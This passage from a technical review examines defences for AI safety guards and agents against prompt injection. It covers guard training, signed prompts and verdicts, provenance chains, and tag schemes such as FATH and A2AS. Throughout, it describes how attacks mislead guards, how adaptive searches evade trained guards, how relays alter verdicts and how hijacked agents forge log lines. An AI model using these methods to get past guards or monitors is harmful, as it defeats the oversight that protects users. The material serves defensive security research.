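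Kanwat then tried to protect Shieldstral. He first tried the simplest defence, a directive in the policy for the guard to disregard instructions in the content. It had no effect because the attack doesn't rely on an instruction, so the guard could follow the directive and still judge the wrong text.

Next he put two boundary tokens around the content. They were unused entries in Shieldstral's vocabulary, and he confirmed that no content could produce them. The guard cleared 76.8% of the attacks with these tokens and 75.0% without them. The unforgeable boundary didn't help because Shieldstral had never learned what the tokens meant. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model must learn to use a mark before the mark can protect it.

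### A target based on the most harmful part

Kanwat's training teaches the guard to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part. He generated the attacks himself, so he knew where each part began and ended. A frozen copy of the original guard scores the whole text and each part separately, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The highest of these scores becomes the target:

target(*c*) = max( *f*₀(*c*), max over the parts *s* of *f*₀(*s*) ),

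where *c* is the whole text and *f*₀ is the frozen guard's score. These invented scores show how it works:

| Text | Whole | First part | Second part | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 0.04 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Harmful request, then harmless text | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Harmless newsletter, then harmful request | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two parts that are harmful only together | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

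In the second row, the attack has misled the frozen guard into scoring the whole text at 0.02. The guard in training starts with the same mistake. Its loss is

−[*t* ln *p* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *t* is the target and *p* is its own score. At *p* = 0.02 the loss is about 3.8, and at *p* = 0.97 it is about 0.13, so training pushes the score up. At run time, the trained guard reads the whole text once and doesn't need to know where the parts are.

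A simpler target would be the score of the original item without the attacker's additions. It would be right in the second row, but in the third it would be 0.03, and the guard would learn to overlook a harmful request that follows a harmless text. Kanwat tested this by adding a harmful substitute text to harmless items. A guard trained with the simpler target flagged 0.8% of them, while the guard trained with the maximum flagged all of them.

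Kanwat made 15,000 of the 16,250 training examples from 5,000 items, using each item once in its clean form and twice with added text, which was nearly always an attack. The other 1,250 were harmless documents with a visible structure, such as forms, chat logs and lists of questions and answers. Without these, the guard might have learned to flag anything that looked like a form. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

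### Results on Shieldstral

Kanwat tested the trained guard on attack types, substitute texts and imitated questions that were absent from its training data. He compared it with two defences that need no training. One flags any content that matches a fixed list of format patterns, and the other uses the same list to split the content into pieces, scores each piece and takes the highest score. He measured attack success only on items that the guard flags when no attack is applied.

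| Defence | Attack success | Harmful items flagged without attack | False positive rate | Structured harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Boundary tokens, no training | 76.8% | 47.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| Pattern list | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 58.6% |
| Splitting and scoring each piece | 23.4% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Training | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 5.0% |
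| Training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

The pattern list stopped every attack of the kinds used in training. The attacks it missed used formats that were not on the list, and a longer list would catch those until an attacker found another format. The pattern list also flagged more than half of the harmless documents with a visible structure.

Training reduced hijacking but did not make Shieldstral better at identifying harmful content. Even without an attack, the trained guard still missed more than half of the harmful items, because it learned from the original guard's scores. Its accuracy on clean texts fell only slightly, but the sample was too small to rule out a loss larger than Kanwat had said he would accept.

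In this test, boundary tokens made little difference once the guard was trained, perhaps because the rule it learned applies to the whole content regardless of where it begins and ends.

The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed. The range for training alone comes from two training runs, and the figure with boundary tokens comes from one. Kanwat wrote down his predictions in advance, but after a first round of results he added the test with unseen substitute texts, the two untrained comparisons and the search described below. He discloses these additions and has released the code and the data behind every figure.

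The method raised false positives more on other guards than on Shieldstral. On Llama Guard 3, training cut attack success from 82.0% to 2.5%, in a test that reused the substitute texts from training. But among harmless items that contained an imitated task with harmless content, the share it flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. That share rose from 10.5% to 25.9% on Qwen3Guard, but only from 0.2% to 0.7% on Shieldstral. Kanwat doesn't know why the increase was so much larger on the other two guards.

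### An adaptive search against the trained guard

The low success rates in the table are for attacks that Kanwat wrote without using the trained guard's scores. He then ran a search on 50 harmful items that the guard flagged on their own. For each item, the search could query the guard up to 300 times and keep the changes that lowered the guard's score.

The search got past the original guard on all 50 items, the trained guard on 47, and the guard with both training and boundary tokens on 34. A second search, which tried every form in Kanwat's catalogue without using the scores to guide it, got past each trained version on only 4. An attack that used the trained guard's weights succeeded on all 20 items tested. Kanwat did not run that attack on the version with boundary tokens, so an attacker could get past that version on at least 34 items, and possibly more.

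Most of the successful texts used an arrangement that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples, so broader training might stop some of them, though not necessarily all. Varying the position of the injections repaired SecAlign in a similar way. On 26 of the 47 items, the same search also found harmless text that cleared the trained guard without imitating the guard's task. This looks more like evasion than hijacking, and boundary marks are not designed to prevent it.

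Boundary tokens clearly helped the trained guard in only one result, the drop from 47 items to 34. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the result rests on 50 items and one training run for each version.

An attacker could run this search on a private copy, as with the public encoders, because Shieldstral's weights are public and Kanwat has released a trained version. An operator could train a guard and keep its weights secret, but Kanwat did not test whether texts found on one trained copy also work on another.

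## What a signature on a guard's prompt proves

Unlike training and boundary tokens, which affect how a guard treats the text it reads, a signature works outside the guard. It lets ordinary software check that the guard prompt is the one the operator approved, or that a recorded verdict came from the gateway. Neither check depends on the model's behaviour, so signing can be analysed as a protocol, treating the guard as a box that takes in text and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

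### From signed prompt to signed verdict

Suppose the company that runs the email assistant has written a guard prompt *p*. The protocol has five steps:

1. The operator puts *p* in a record with a version number *v*, the identifier *g* of the guard model and an expiry date *e*, and signs it: *s*₁ = Sign(operator's key, *H*("guard prompt" ‖ enc(*p*, *v*, *g*, *e*))). Here enc turns the record into bytes, and *H* is a hash function, which reduces a text of any length to a short value. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same value.
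2. The gateway verifies *s*₁ with the operator's public key. It also checks that the record hasn't expired, that *g* is the model it is about to call, and that *v* is no lower than the highest version it has accepted before. If any check fails, it stops, and the email doesn't reach the agent.
3. The gateway inserts the stranger's email *x* into the prompt and sends the combined text to the guard.
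4. The guard answers with a verdict *y*.
5. The gateway signs the verdict: *s*₂ = Sign(gateway's key, *H*("verdict" ‖ enc(*H*(*x*), *H*(*p*), *v*, *g*, *y*, *n*, *t*))), where *n* is a random number the framework chose for this request and *t* is the time.

Before the framework adds the email to the agent's input, it verifies *s*₂, checks that *n* is the number it sent, and compares *H*(*x*) with the hash of the email it is about to add.

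The encoding must never give the same bytes for two different records. Suppose the software just joined the fields together, and two prompts were identical except that one ended in "rule 1" and the other in "rule 11". Version 12 of the first and version 2 of the second would both become "rule 112", so a signature on one could be valid for the other. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which uses signatures to authorise missions for robots, rules this out and also requires that the same record always give the same bytes. The labels "guard prompt" and "verdict" stop anyone from using a signature made for one purpose for the other. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) also signs a text together with its metadata, for a scheme in which the model itself reads the tags.

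The operator also has to sign everything that shapes the guard's input. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing some files, such as the model's weights, but not templates or configuration. An attacker who can't alter the guard prompt could then alter the chat template that joins it to the email. The paper's attack works through such unsigned files. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. In the email example, the signed record should include hashes of the template and any threshold settings.

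In step 5, the gateway should hash the prompt it sent, not whatever prompt is in storage when somebody later asks for a receipt. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, follows this rule by copying the policy's hash from the record made at the time of the decision. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires a receipt that also identifies the user, the agent and the service account, and gives the reason for the decision.

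### An altered prompt, a misled guard and a forged verdict

In the first case, an attacker gains write access to the database that stores the guard prompt and adds an exception for messages from their own address. The text no longer matches *s*₁, so verification fails and the gateway stops. The attacker can interrupt the service this way but can't make the guard run on the altered prompt.

System prompts are sometimes stored in writable databases. In early 2026 the security firm Codewall got into the production database of Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey. Codewall reports in *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that the database also held Lilli's system prompts, including its rules on what to refuse. It says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, but does not claim to have done so itself. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's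 internal AI platform in two hours*, McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them, and the security analyst Edward Kiledjian thought Codewall had overstated what it demonstrated.

A signature check would detect such a rewrite if the keys were stored outside the database that holds the prompt. If the gateway read the operator's public key from that same database, the attacker could replace it with their own and sign the altered prompt.

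In the second case, nobody changes the guard prompt. The stranger's email misleads the guard into judging a harmless sentence, and the guard answers "safe". The signature on the prompt is valid. The gateway's signature on the verdict is also valid, because the record correctly states which prompt, model and email produced the answer. The verdict is still wrong, and the framework passes the email to the agent.

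Signing doesn't make the email any less likely to mislead the guard, because the gateway removes the signature before step 3 and the guard receives the same tokens it would have received without one. Kanwat's attacks, for example, left the guard prompts unaltered, so signing those prompts would not have changed his success rates. The signed record helps only afterwards. If the company has kept the email, it can repeat the test with the same prompt and model, and it can look up other messages that the guard cleared under the same version.

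In the third case, the guard has flagged the email, but an earlier message has already hijacked the agent, which writes "guard verdict: safe" in its own log. An investigator needs signatures to tell this line from a real verdict. The line has no valid *s*₂, and the agent can't make one without the gateway's key. It also can't reuse a genuine "safe" verdict from another email, because *H*(*x*) won't match. A message authentication code would be weaker, because every program that can check a verdict could also forge one.

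An agent that can delete log entries can remove an "unsafe" verdict without forging anything. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. *PerceptFence* (2026) uses such a chain for decisions about shared screens, and reports that its check detects altered or reordered entries but accepts a log that is empty or missing its last entries. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that anyone who holds a later record, or a signed statement of the chain's latest hash, can detect the removal. The gateway should therefore regularly send its latest hash to a place where the agent can't write.

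### What each signature covers

Software distributors have faced several of these attacks for years. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, describes three of them. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a client to install an older version than the one it has on record. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the same outdated information so that the client never detects an update. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines genuine files that never belonged together. With guard prompts, a rollback would restore a version with a known gap, and a freeze would stop the corrected version from arriving.

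| Threat | Signature on the prompt | Signature on the verdict | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the stored prompt | Detects it | – | A public key the attacker can't replace |
| Substitution of a genuine prompt written for another model | Detects it if the gateway compares the model identifier | Records which prompt ran | A field for the task, if several guards share a model |
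| Rollback to an older prompt | Remains valid | Records the version | A gateway that remembers the highest version |
| Freeze on an outdated prompt | Remains valid until expiry | Records the version | A short expiry period |
| Replay of an old verdict for a new request | – | Detects it through *n* | A framework that compares *n* |
| Transfer of a verdict to another email | – | Detects it through *H*(*x*) | A framework that hashes what the agent will read |
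| Forged verdict | – | Detects it | Somebody who checks |
| Deleted verdict | – | Doesn't detect it | A hash chain with its latest value stored elsewhere |
| Email that misleads the guard | Remains valid | Remains valid | A defence against hijacking and evasion |

A signature alone doesn't prevent rollback to an old prompt, because the operator signed that prompt too. The gateway detects the rollback only because it has a record of a higher version. A gateway restored from a backup may have lost that record, and then only the expiry date protects it.

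### Inherited restrictions in *Protecting Context and Prompts*

A more ambitious design also signs the instructions that an agent writes for itself as it works. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, start from the fact that one request usually leads to several others. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the agent turns this into a search, then a request to read each result. They call each of these a derived prompt, and sign it as

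*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, σ),

where σ is a signature over the other fields made with the agent's key. Every derived prompt also includes the text and signature of its immediate parent and of the root, the employee's original request. A verifier can thus trace any later instruction back to what she asked for.

The policy consists of allowed resources *A*, denied resources *D* and constraints *C*, such as a limit on how often the agent may act. A derived prompt inherits its policy by three rules:

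- *A*_child = *A*_parent ∩ *A*_tool ∩ *A*_org, so a resource is allowed only if the parent, the tool and the organisation all allow it.
- *D*_child = *D*_parent ∪ *D*_tool ∪ *D*_org, so a resource is denied if any of them denies it.
- *C*_child is the strictest of the three sets of constraints.

These invented policies show the rules at work on the request for a summary:

| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Messages per request |
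|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Search, read | Delete | 50 |
| Mail tool | Search, read, send, delete | – | 200 |
| Company | Search, read, send | Files with "credential" in the name | 100 |
| Derived prompt | Search, read | Delete, files with "credential" in the name | 50 |

Now the stranger's email leads the agent to try to forward a contract. The agent proposes a call to the sending tool, and ordinary software at the tool's boundary verifies the signature and works out the policy. Sending isn't in the allowed set, so the software blocks the call, however the email was worded and however the agent interpreted it.

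Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about such chains:

1. A derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent.
2. A resource denied at one step stays denied at every later step.
3. No chain is longer than a fixed maximum.
4. If the root request denies a resource, no later prompt can reach it.

The first two claims hold because taking an intersection cannot add to the allowed set, taking a union cannot remove anything from the denied set, and the constraints cannot become looser. The third holds because the verifier rejects anything over the limit. The fourth is the second applied to the root.

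A hijacked agent signs its derived prompts with its own valid key, so the forwarding instruction arrives correctly signed and with a correct lineage. The policy, rather than the signature, stops the instruction. The cryptography ensures that the agent can't drop an inherited restriction without detection.

A similar limit applies to the agent's stored history, which Rajagopalan and Rao protect with a hash chain:

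*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ result).

Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function, σ is the signature on the agent's call, and the result is what the tool returned. If somebody inserts "the user is an administrator" into the stored history, the chain no longer verifies, but if the same sentence arrives in the stranger's email, it enters the chain as usual because it is part of a genuine search result. Sequence numbers prevent replay, since each signed call includes the current number and the verifier rejects any other.

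The permissions also don't separate proper uses of an allowed tool from improper ones. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the contract to a partner, so that sending is allowed. If an email swaps the partner's address for the stranger's, the resulting call passes every rule unless a constraint lists the permitted recipients. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their mechanisms "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

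For such cases they offer an optional layer in which a language model compares the current operation with the root request and scores how far it has drifted, from 0 to 1. They describe the score as deterministic, but a deterministic score can still be wrong. They class this layer as advisory in one table but list the guarantee against drift as cryptographic in another. The cryptography guarantees only that the scorer receives the employee's real request. A model still has to judge whether the operation serves that request, and the attacker may have chosen some of the operation's wording. The scorer is then an action guard with the same weaknesses as other prompted guards.

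The paper reports 100% detection with no false positives across six categories of attack, at an overhead of 1.8%. It describes one representative attack per category but doesn't state how many attacks or harmless requests the researchers tried, and the full evaluation is left to appendices that would be released after acceptance. None of the six is an attempt to mislead the drift scorer. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, and the implementation extends the MACAW platform. Any claim about how well the drift score works depends on this evaluation, although the theorems don't.

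### HDP and AEX on the limits of provenance

Two other proposals are unusually explicit about what a record of origin fails to prove. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, presents a protocol for tracing an agent's action back to the person who authorised it. The employee's request produces a token that states who she is, what she authorised, for which session and until when. Each agent that passes the task on adds a "hop", an entry with a short summary of what it is doing. The signature on hop *n* covers

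[root signature, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, new hop],

so changing an earlier hop invalidates that hop's signature and all later ones. A verifier checks the protocol version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the length of the chain and the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock. Dalugoda puts the time for ten hops at under two milliseconds.

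Dalugoda writes that HDP does not prevent prompt injection at the level of meaning. If an injected instruction makes the agent act without adding a hop, an auditor can notice the gap. But if the email gets a legitimate agent to forward the contract and record a genuine hop that says "sent document as requested", the protocol can't detect the injection. Similarly, when a guard is misled, the gateway puts a valid signature on its wrong verdict. HDP also only records what the employee authorised and leaves enforcement to other software.

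*Tracekit Box* (2026) handles part of this problem by labelling signed observations about settings and approvals as trusted, and those derived from what the agent's virtual machine sent as untrusted. A reviewer would then know that the summary in the hop was only the agent's account of its own action.

In HDP version 0.1, every hop signature uses the issuer's key, so it shows that the issuer recorded a hop, not that a particular agent produced it. A hijacked agent with free use of that key could add invented hops that verify. Like *PerceptFence*'s log, HDP would also miss a deletion from the end. Dalugoda lists removal among the changes that break the chain, but removing the last hop leaves no later signature to fail, and none of the seven checks would catch it.

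*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the service running a model should sign the link between each request and its answer. For a guard, the request would contain the guard prompt and the email, and the answer would be the verdict. The client can choose to bind the whole request or only certain fields. If it binds only certain fields, the commitment also records which of them were absent, so that nobody can add one unnoticed. If the client marks the signature as required, a service that can't supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. An intermediary that legitimately rewrites the request signs a receipt for the change.

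Guan's list of what AEX does not prove applies closely to guards:

- It doesn't prove that an answer is true, so a signed "safe" may be wrong.
- It doesn't prove that the service added no hidden prompt, so the guard may have had instructions besides the operator's.
- It doesn't prove which model weights ran, so the model identifier *g* remains the service's claim.
- It doesn't prove that an accepted rewrite was correct. An intermediary could shorten the email for the guard while the agent receives all of it.

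The third limit matters in practice. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, in which 45.83% of the endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. An operator that runs its own guard can also check the model's files. *BadEngram* (2026) provides a verifier that hashes every file before loading the model and compares the hashes with a signed list. The verifier accepted an unmodified model and rejected one in which an attack had changed six components.

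In Guan's prototype, verification at the gateway took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated model, so this shows only that the cryptography is fast. Guan also warns that hashes can leak information. Someone with access to the records could confirm a guess at a short or predictable text by hashing the guess and comparing the result. A log containing *H*(*x*) for every email would have this problem.

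### Keeping the keys

All these guarantees assume the private keys stay private, and Dalugoda treats a stolen key as outside the protocol's threat model. A thief with the operator's key could sign any guard prompt and choose its expiry date. They could also sign a record with a very high version number. The gateway would then reject the operator's genuine prompts as rollbacks until somebody reset its memory.

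The operator needs its key only when it releases a new prompt, so it can keep the key offline. *Governable AI* (2025) demonstrates using a key held in a hardware chip to sign a program that enforces rules on an AI system, and the same procedure works for rule files. The gateway's key is harder to protect because the gateway needs it for every email. The two keys should therefore be separate, so that someone who steals the gateway's key can forge verdicts but can't change the guard's instructions. This follows the advice of The Update Framework, which recommends placing little trust in keys that are online or in automated use, requiring several signatures for important changes, and being able to revoke a key quickly.

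To replace a signing key routinely, the operator signs new records with a new key, and verifiers keep the old public key until everything signed with it has expired. If the old key is stolen, verifiers must drop it at once. This also invalidates every genuine record signed with it, so the operator must sign the current guard prompt again with a new key before the gateway can resume work.

Verifiers also need a way to decide whose keys to accept. Guan has each issuer publish its public keys at a known web address, but notes that finding a key there doesn't show that its owner is trustworthy. The verifier needs its own list of accepted issuers. If that list includes an untrustworthy issuer, a valid signature from that issuer proves only that it signed the prompt.

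### A compromised gateway

An attacker who controls the gateway can skip the check on the guard prompt, send the guard a harmless text instead of the email, or sign "safe" without calling the guard. Keeping the key in a chip doesn't help, because the gateway can have the chip sign anything. *CATP* acknowledges the same limit for its signed receipts, which "cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty".

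A guard's answer may also be changed between the model and an honest gateway. Many agents reach hosted models through a relay, a service that forwards requests for a lower price or from regions the provider doesn't serve. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that the relay decrypts each message to forward it, so it can change the answer. In their tests on one benchmark, a relay that rewrote a single field misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still completed. A relay could change a guard's "unsafe" to "safe" in the same way, and the gateway would then sign the false answer.

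The proposed solution is for the model's provider to sign the fields that determine what the agent does, and for a small program on the user's side to verify the signature. The provider signs a standard form of these fields because relays often reformat messages harmlessly, and a signature over the raw text would cause genuine responses to be rejected. In the evaluation, the scheme rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. It protects a guard's verdict only if the provider takes part and the verdict is in a signed field. If the agent framework checks the provider's signature directly, it can also detect when a compromised gateway has altered the guard's answer.

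Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, deal with a dishonest operator, who claims to run a guard but doesn't. They place the guard's software and the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose hardware can certify which program it loaded. The environment produces a signed statement with two parts:

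- a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the public program that runs the guard
- a commitment *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's input and *r* the response

A user who has the program's source can check *m* by computing its expected value. The researchers changed a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a byte of the statement in 100 and the response in 100, and verification failed every time. The environment made the guards and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and the statement took about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

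This moves trust from the operator to the maker of the environment, in this case Amazon's cloud service. It also requires some trust in the program, which might have a flaw that lets the agent bypass the guard. In the experiments, the guard model ran elsewhere and the certified program called it over the internet, so the hardware certified the call but not the model.

The guard can still be wrong. Llama Guard 3, one of the guards tested, caught 54% of the unsafe items. Since the guard has to be public for users to recognise it, a malicious developer can study it to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

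### An authorised signer and a bad prompt

A signed prompt can be bad even when the keys are safe and the gateway is honest. An employee with signing rights might add an exception for messages that quote a support-ticket number, either to reduce false alarms or to let an accomplice's mail through. Every check in the protocol would still pass. *BadEngram* acknowledges the same limitation in its signed list of files, which can't detect a malicious file that the producer signed. Rajagopalan and Rao describe the problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and call policy writing their biggest limitation.

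Signing procedures can reduce this risk. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes signed collections of documents in which one key is enough to add a text, but changing an existing text takes signatures from several editors. A public log records what the signers have released. If guard prompts were handled the same way, a malicious employee would need accomplices to change one, and outsiders could see when it had changed. Honest reviewers can still all miss a gap in the prompt, so the operator should also test each version against known attacks and harmless mail before signing it.

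If the gateway accepts a bad prompt as version 8, the operator can't restore version 7, because the gateway would reject it as a rollback. The operator has to sign the old text again as version 9. An attacker who can block updates can keep the gateway on version 8, but only until that version expires.

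## Tests of models told to obey only signed or tagged text

A signature that the gateway removes can't affect how the model reads the email, so some designs leave a signature or another mark in the prompt and tell the model to obey only text that carries it. Protection then depends partly on software, which can verify the mark exactly, and partly on the model, which may not follow the rule. Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 divide the work differently between the software and the model.

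### Signed-Prompt

In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) proposed replacing sensitive commands with secret words. When the employee writes "delete this file", an encoder swaps "delete" for a string of letters that doesn't occur in ordinary language. The encoder doesn't process the stranger's email, so any "delete" in it stays unchanged. The assistant turns the secret word into the real deletion command, and the ordinary word into a command that only produces an error. A program outside the model then runs whichever command the assistant wrote.

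A simple search-and-replace would miss requests that are in other languages or only imply deletion, so Suo used GPT-4 as the encoder. The encoder made the right substitution in every direct or reworded request and in 96.67% of those that only implied deletion. Suo then built two assistants, one by prompting GPT-4 and one by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model. Neither assistant turned an attacker's unsigned command into a real deletion. The GPT-4 assistant carried out all the signed commands, while the ChatGLM assistant carried out 73% to 100%, depending on the type of request.

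Suo reports only percentages, but 96.67% would be 29 out of 30. If each group contained 30 commands, a group with no successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. The attacks were all plain unsigned commands, and none came from an attacker who knew the scheme. Such an attacker might not need the secret word, because the outside program runs any real deletion command the model writes, whatever led the model to write it.

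Despite its name, the scheme relies on a shared secret rather than digital signatures. Suo's secret word is the same for every deletion, and the model must be given the word to recognise it. The word is shared like the key of a message authentication code, but it gives weaker protection. An authentication code stolen from one message can't authorise a different message, whereas anyone who sees the secret word once can use it to delete any file until the operator changes the word. Suo acknowledges that the word must not leak, and suggests giving each user a different set of words.

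*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings. Its automated attacker extracted every embedded secret from all three, and needed no more than 10 rounds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

A model may also let in someone who doesn't know the secret. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines recorded answers from Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts that should grant access only to someone with a secret code. In 43 of these defences, the model accepted the right code and refused a wrong guess, but also accepted a text that merely claimed to be the right code. The paper describes a support desk with the same flaw, where a single email unlocks every customer's order details. It proves that the desk is robust, by the paper's own definition, if and only if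 the model never accepts the same email for two different credentials. Software that requires an exact match always meets this condition.

The encoder is another weak point, because if the employee pastes a stranger's message into her request, it may sign the stranger's commands along with hers. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) proposes a check for a similar case, in which one agent signs a list of requirements for another. Before signing, software traces each requirement to the passage it came from. If the user didn't write that passage, the software must mark the requirement as untrusted and can't sign it as mandatory without confirmation.

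### How FATH handles a request

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, let the model answer every instruction it finds, including the attacker's, and use software to discard the unwanted answers. For each request, the software generates five new tags with HMAC, a standard way of making authentication codes from a hash function. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of an email, and the email tells the assistant to add a link. The request goes through three stages:

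1. **Formatting.** The software encloses the employee's request in the first tag and the email in the second.
2. **Policy.** The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning in the third tag, its answer to the employee in the fourth, and its response to any other instruction in the fifth. It also includes worked examples, with and without injections, chosen for their similarity to the employee's request. If the model complies, it writes the summary in the fourth tag and anything it produces for the email's instruction in the fifth.
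3. **Verification.** A short program finds the fourth tag in the model's output and returns only the text inside it, so the employee sees the summary but not the link.

The tags change with every request, so the stranger can't guess the current ones or reuse one that leaked from an old answer. But the software makes the tags before the model writes anything, so they can't authenticate the answer. The program checks only that some text appears inside the right tag, and the model fills in that text after reading the email. If the email causes the model to put the link in the fourth tag, the answer still passes the check.

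### FATH's results in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 examples for each of three attacker goals: inserting a link, answering an unrelated question and performing a different classification task. The table gives the range of attack success across the three goals. The first row uses the strongest general attack. The adaptive attacks were written by hand for each defence.

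| Defence | Attack | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 61–84% | 60–98% |
| Delimiters around the external text | Adaptive | 69–100% | 64–93% |
| Reminder of the task after the text | Adaptive | 47–66% | 33–39% |
| FATH | General | 0–2% | 0–10% |
| FATH | Adaptive | 0% | 26–34% |

On Llama 3, FATH was only slightly better against adaptive attacks than reminding the model of its task, which needs no tags. On GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack did no better than the general ones, which may only mean that the adaptive attack was weak.

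FATH did better in a simulated test of agents with tools. Across 510 harmful scenarios, no attack, including the adaptive one, succeeded on either model, while 99% succeeded on Llama 3 without a defence. An attack optimised with Llama 3's weights succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and never with FATH, though it was only meant to make the model print one word.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to find out which mattered. Without the policy, adaptive attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. Without the authentication tags, they succeeded 6% to 18% of the time. Both parts helped, but the instruction to the model contributed more than the tags did. (The undefended figures given for this comparison are identical to Llama 3's in the main results, which suggests a copying mistake.)

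FATH also lowered the quality of ordinary answers. A model acting as judge rated GPT-3.5's answers 7.9 out of 10 without FATH and 6.9 with it, and Llama 3's answers 8.3 without it and 6.7 with it. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the program removes the model's reasoning. They also had to write a different prompt for each application, and they expect FATH to work less well on models that are worse at following instructions.

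The FATH paper didn't test its method on a guard. A guard would write its verdict in the fourth tag, and software could discard whatever else it wrote. But a guard misled into judging the wrong text would still be answering the operator's question, so it would put its "safe" verdict in the fourth tag too, and the software would accept it.

### FATH on newer models

In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested FATH on newer models than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They first used AgentDojo attacks that were not written to target FATH. Compared with no defence, FATH reduced the attacks' success rate from 69.4% to zero on GPT-5-Chat, from 69.4% to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat, and from 44.4% to 13.9% on the weaker GPT-4o mini.

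They then wrote two attacks against FATH itself, and tried them on tasks of the kind that Wang and colleagues had used.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | GPT-5-Chat | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answer an injected question | 33% | 22% |
| First | Insert a link | 5% | 42% |
| Second | Answer an injected question | 54% | 49% |

Both attacks made the model put the attacker's content inside the authorised tag, and this could happen even when the model had detected the injection. The attacker didn't have to forge or steal a tag, so longer tags or a stronger authentication code wouldn't have helped.

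Weng and colleagues propose a competing defence, and they don't report how many cases they tried or how often the same attacks succeed without FATH, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the difference on GPT-5-Chat is large. FATH appeared to stop every standard attack, but with two hand-written attacks the success rate reached 54%. An automated search might find stronger attacks.

### A2AS

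In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) present a security framework for agents that they hope will become an industry standard. Its contributors include staff of Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase. The framework encloses each piece of input in a tag that names its source, such as the user or a tool, and contains a hash of the input's origin, content and metadata. Software computes the hash and can reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match. A separate instruction in the prompt tells the model to treat everything inside these tags as untrusted and to refuse unsafe requests.

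In one of the paper's examples, an email assistant retrieves 1,337 emails, one of which contains an injection. The tool's response gets a tag and a hash like any other input. The hash would be valid, because the injection was already in the email when the software computed the hash. The assistant notices the injection and leaves it out of its report by following the defensive instruction, without using the hash. According to the paper's list of uses, the hashes mainly keep a record for later investigations.

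Neelou and colleagues compare their hashes to the authentication codes that protect requests between web services, but they don't describe a secret key. Without one, anyone who can alter a stored prompt can also compute a matching hash. The hashes in the examples are only eight hexadecimal characters long. If that is their full length, an attacker could find a different text with the same hash after about 4 billion attempts, which would take an ordinary computer minutes. A copied prompt would also pass the check again, unless the metadata included something new for each request.

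The A2AS paper reports no experiments on agents, guards or any other models, so it doesn't show how well A2AS works. It claims that the defensive instructions significantly reduce attack success, but gives no figures and leaves benchmarking to future work. It warns that models may interpret the instructions differently, and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them. The second warning applies to many guards, because they are small models.

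One part of A2AS works even if the model ignores every tag. An operator can issue a "behaviour certificate" that lists the tools and files an agent may use, and software blocks everything else. A read-only certificate would stop the email assistant from deleting anything.

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested labels similar to those in A2AS on agents that receive tasks from other agents. The labels were plain-language warnings with no cryptography. In 1,200 tests, a malicious message asked the agent to install a program that would send out private files. Han counted a breach whenever the model didn't clearly refuse, even if software later blocked the attack.

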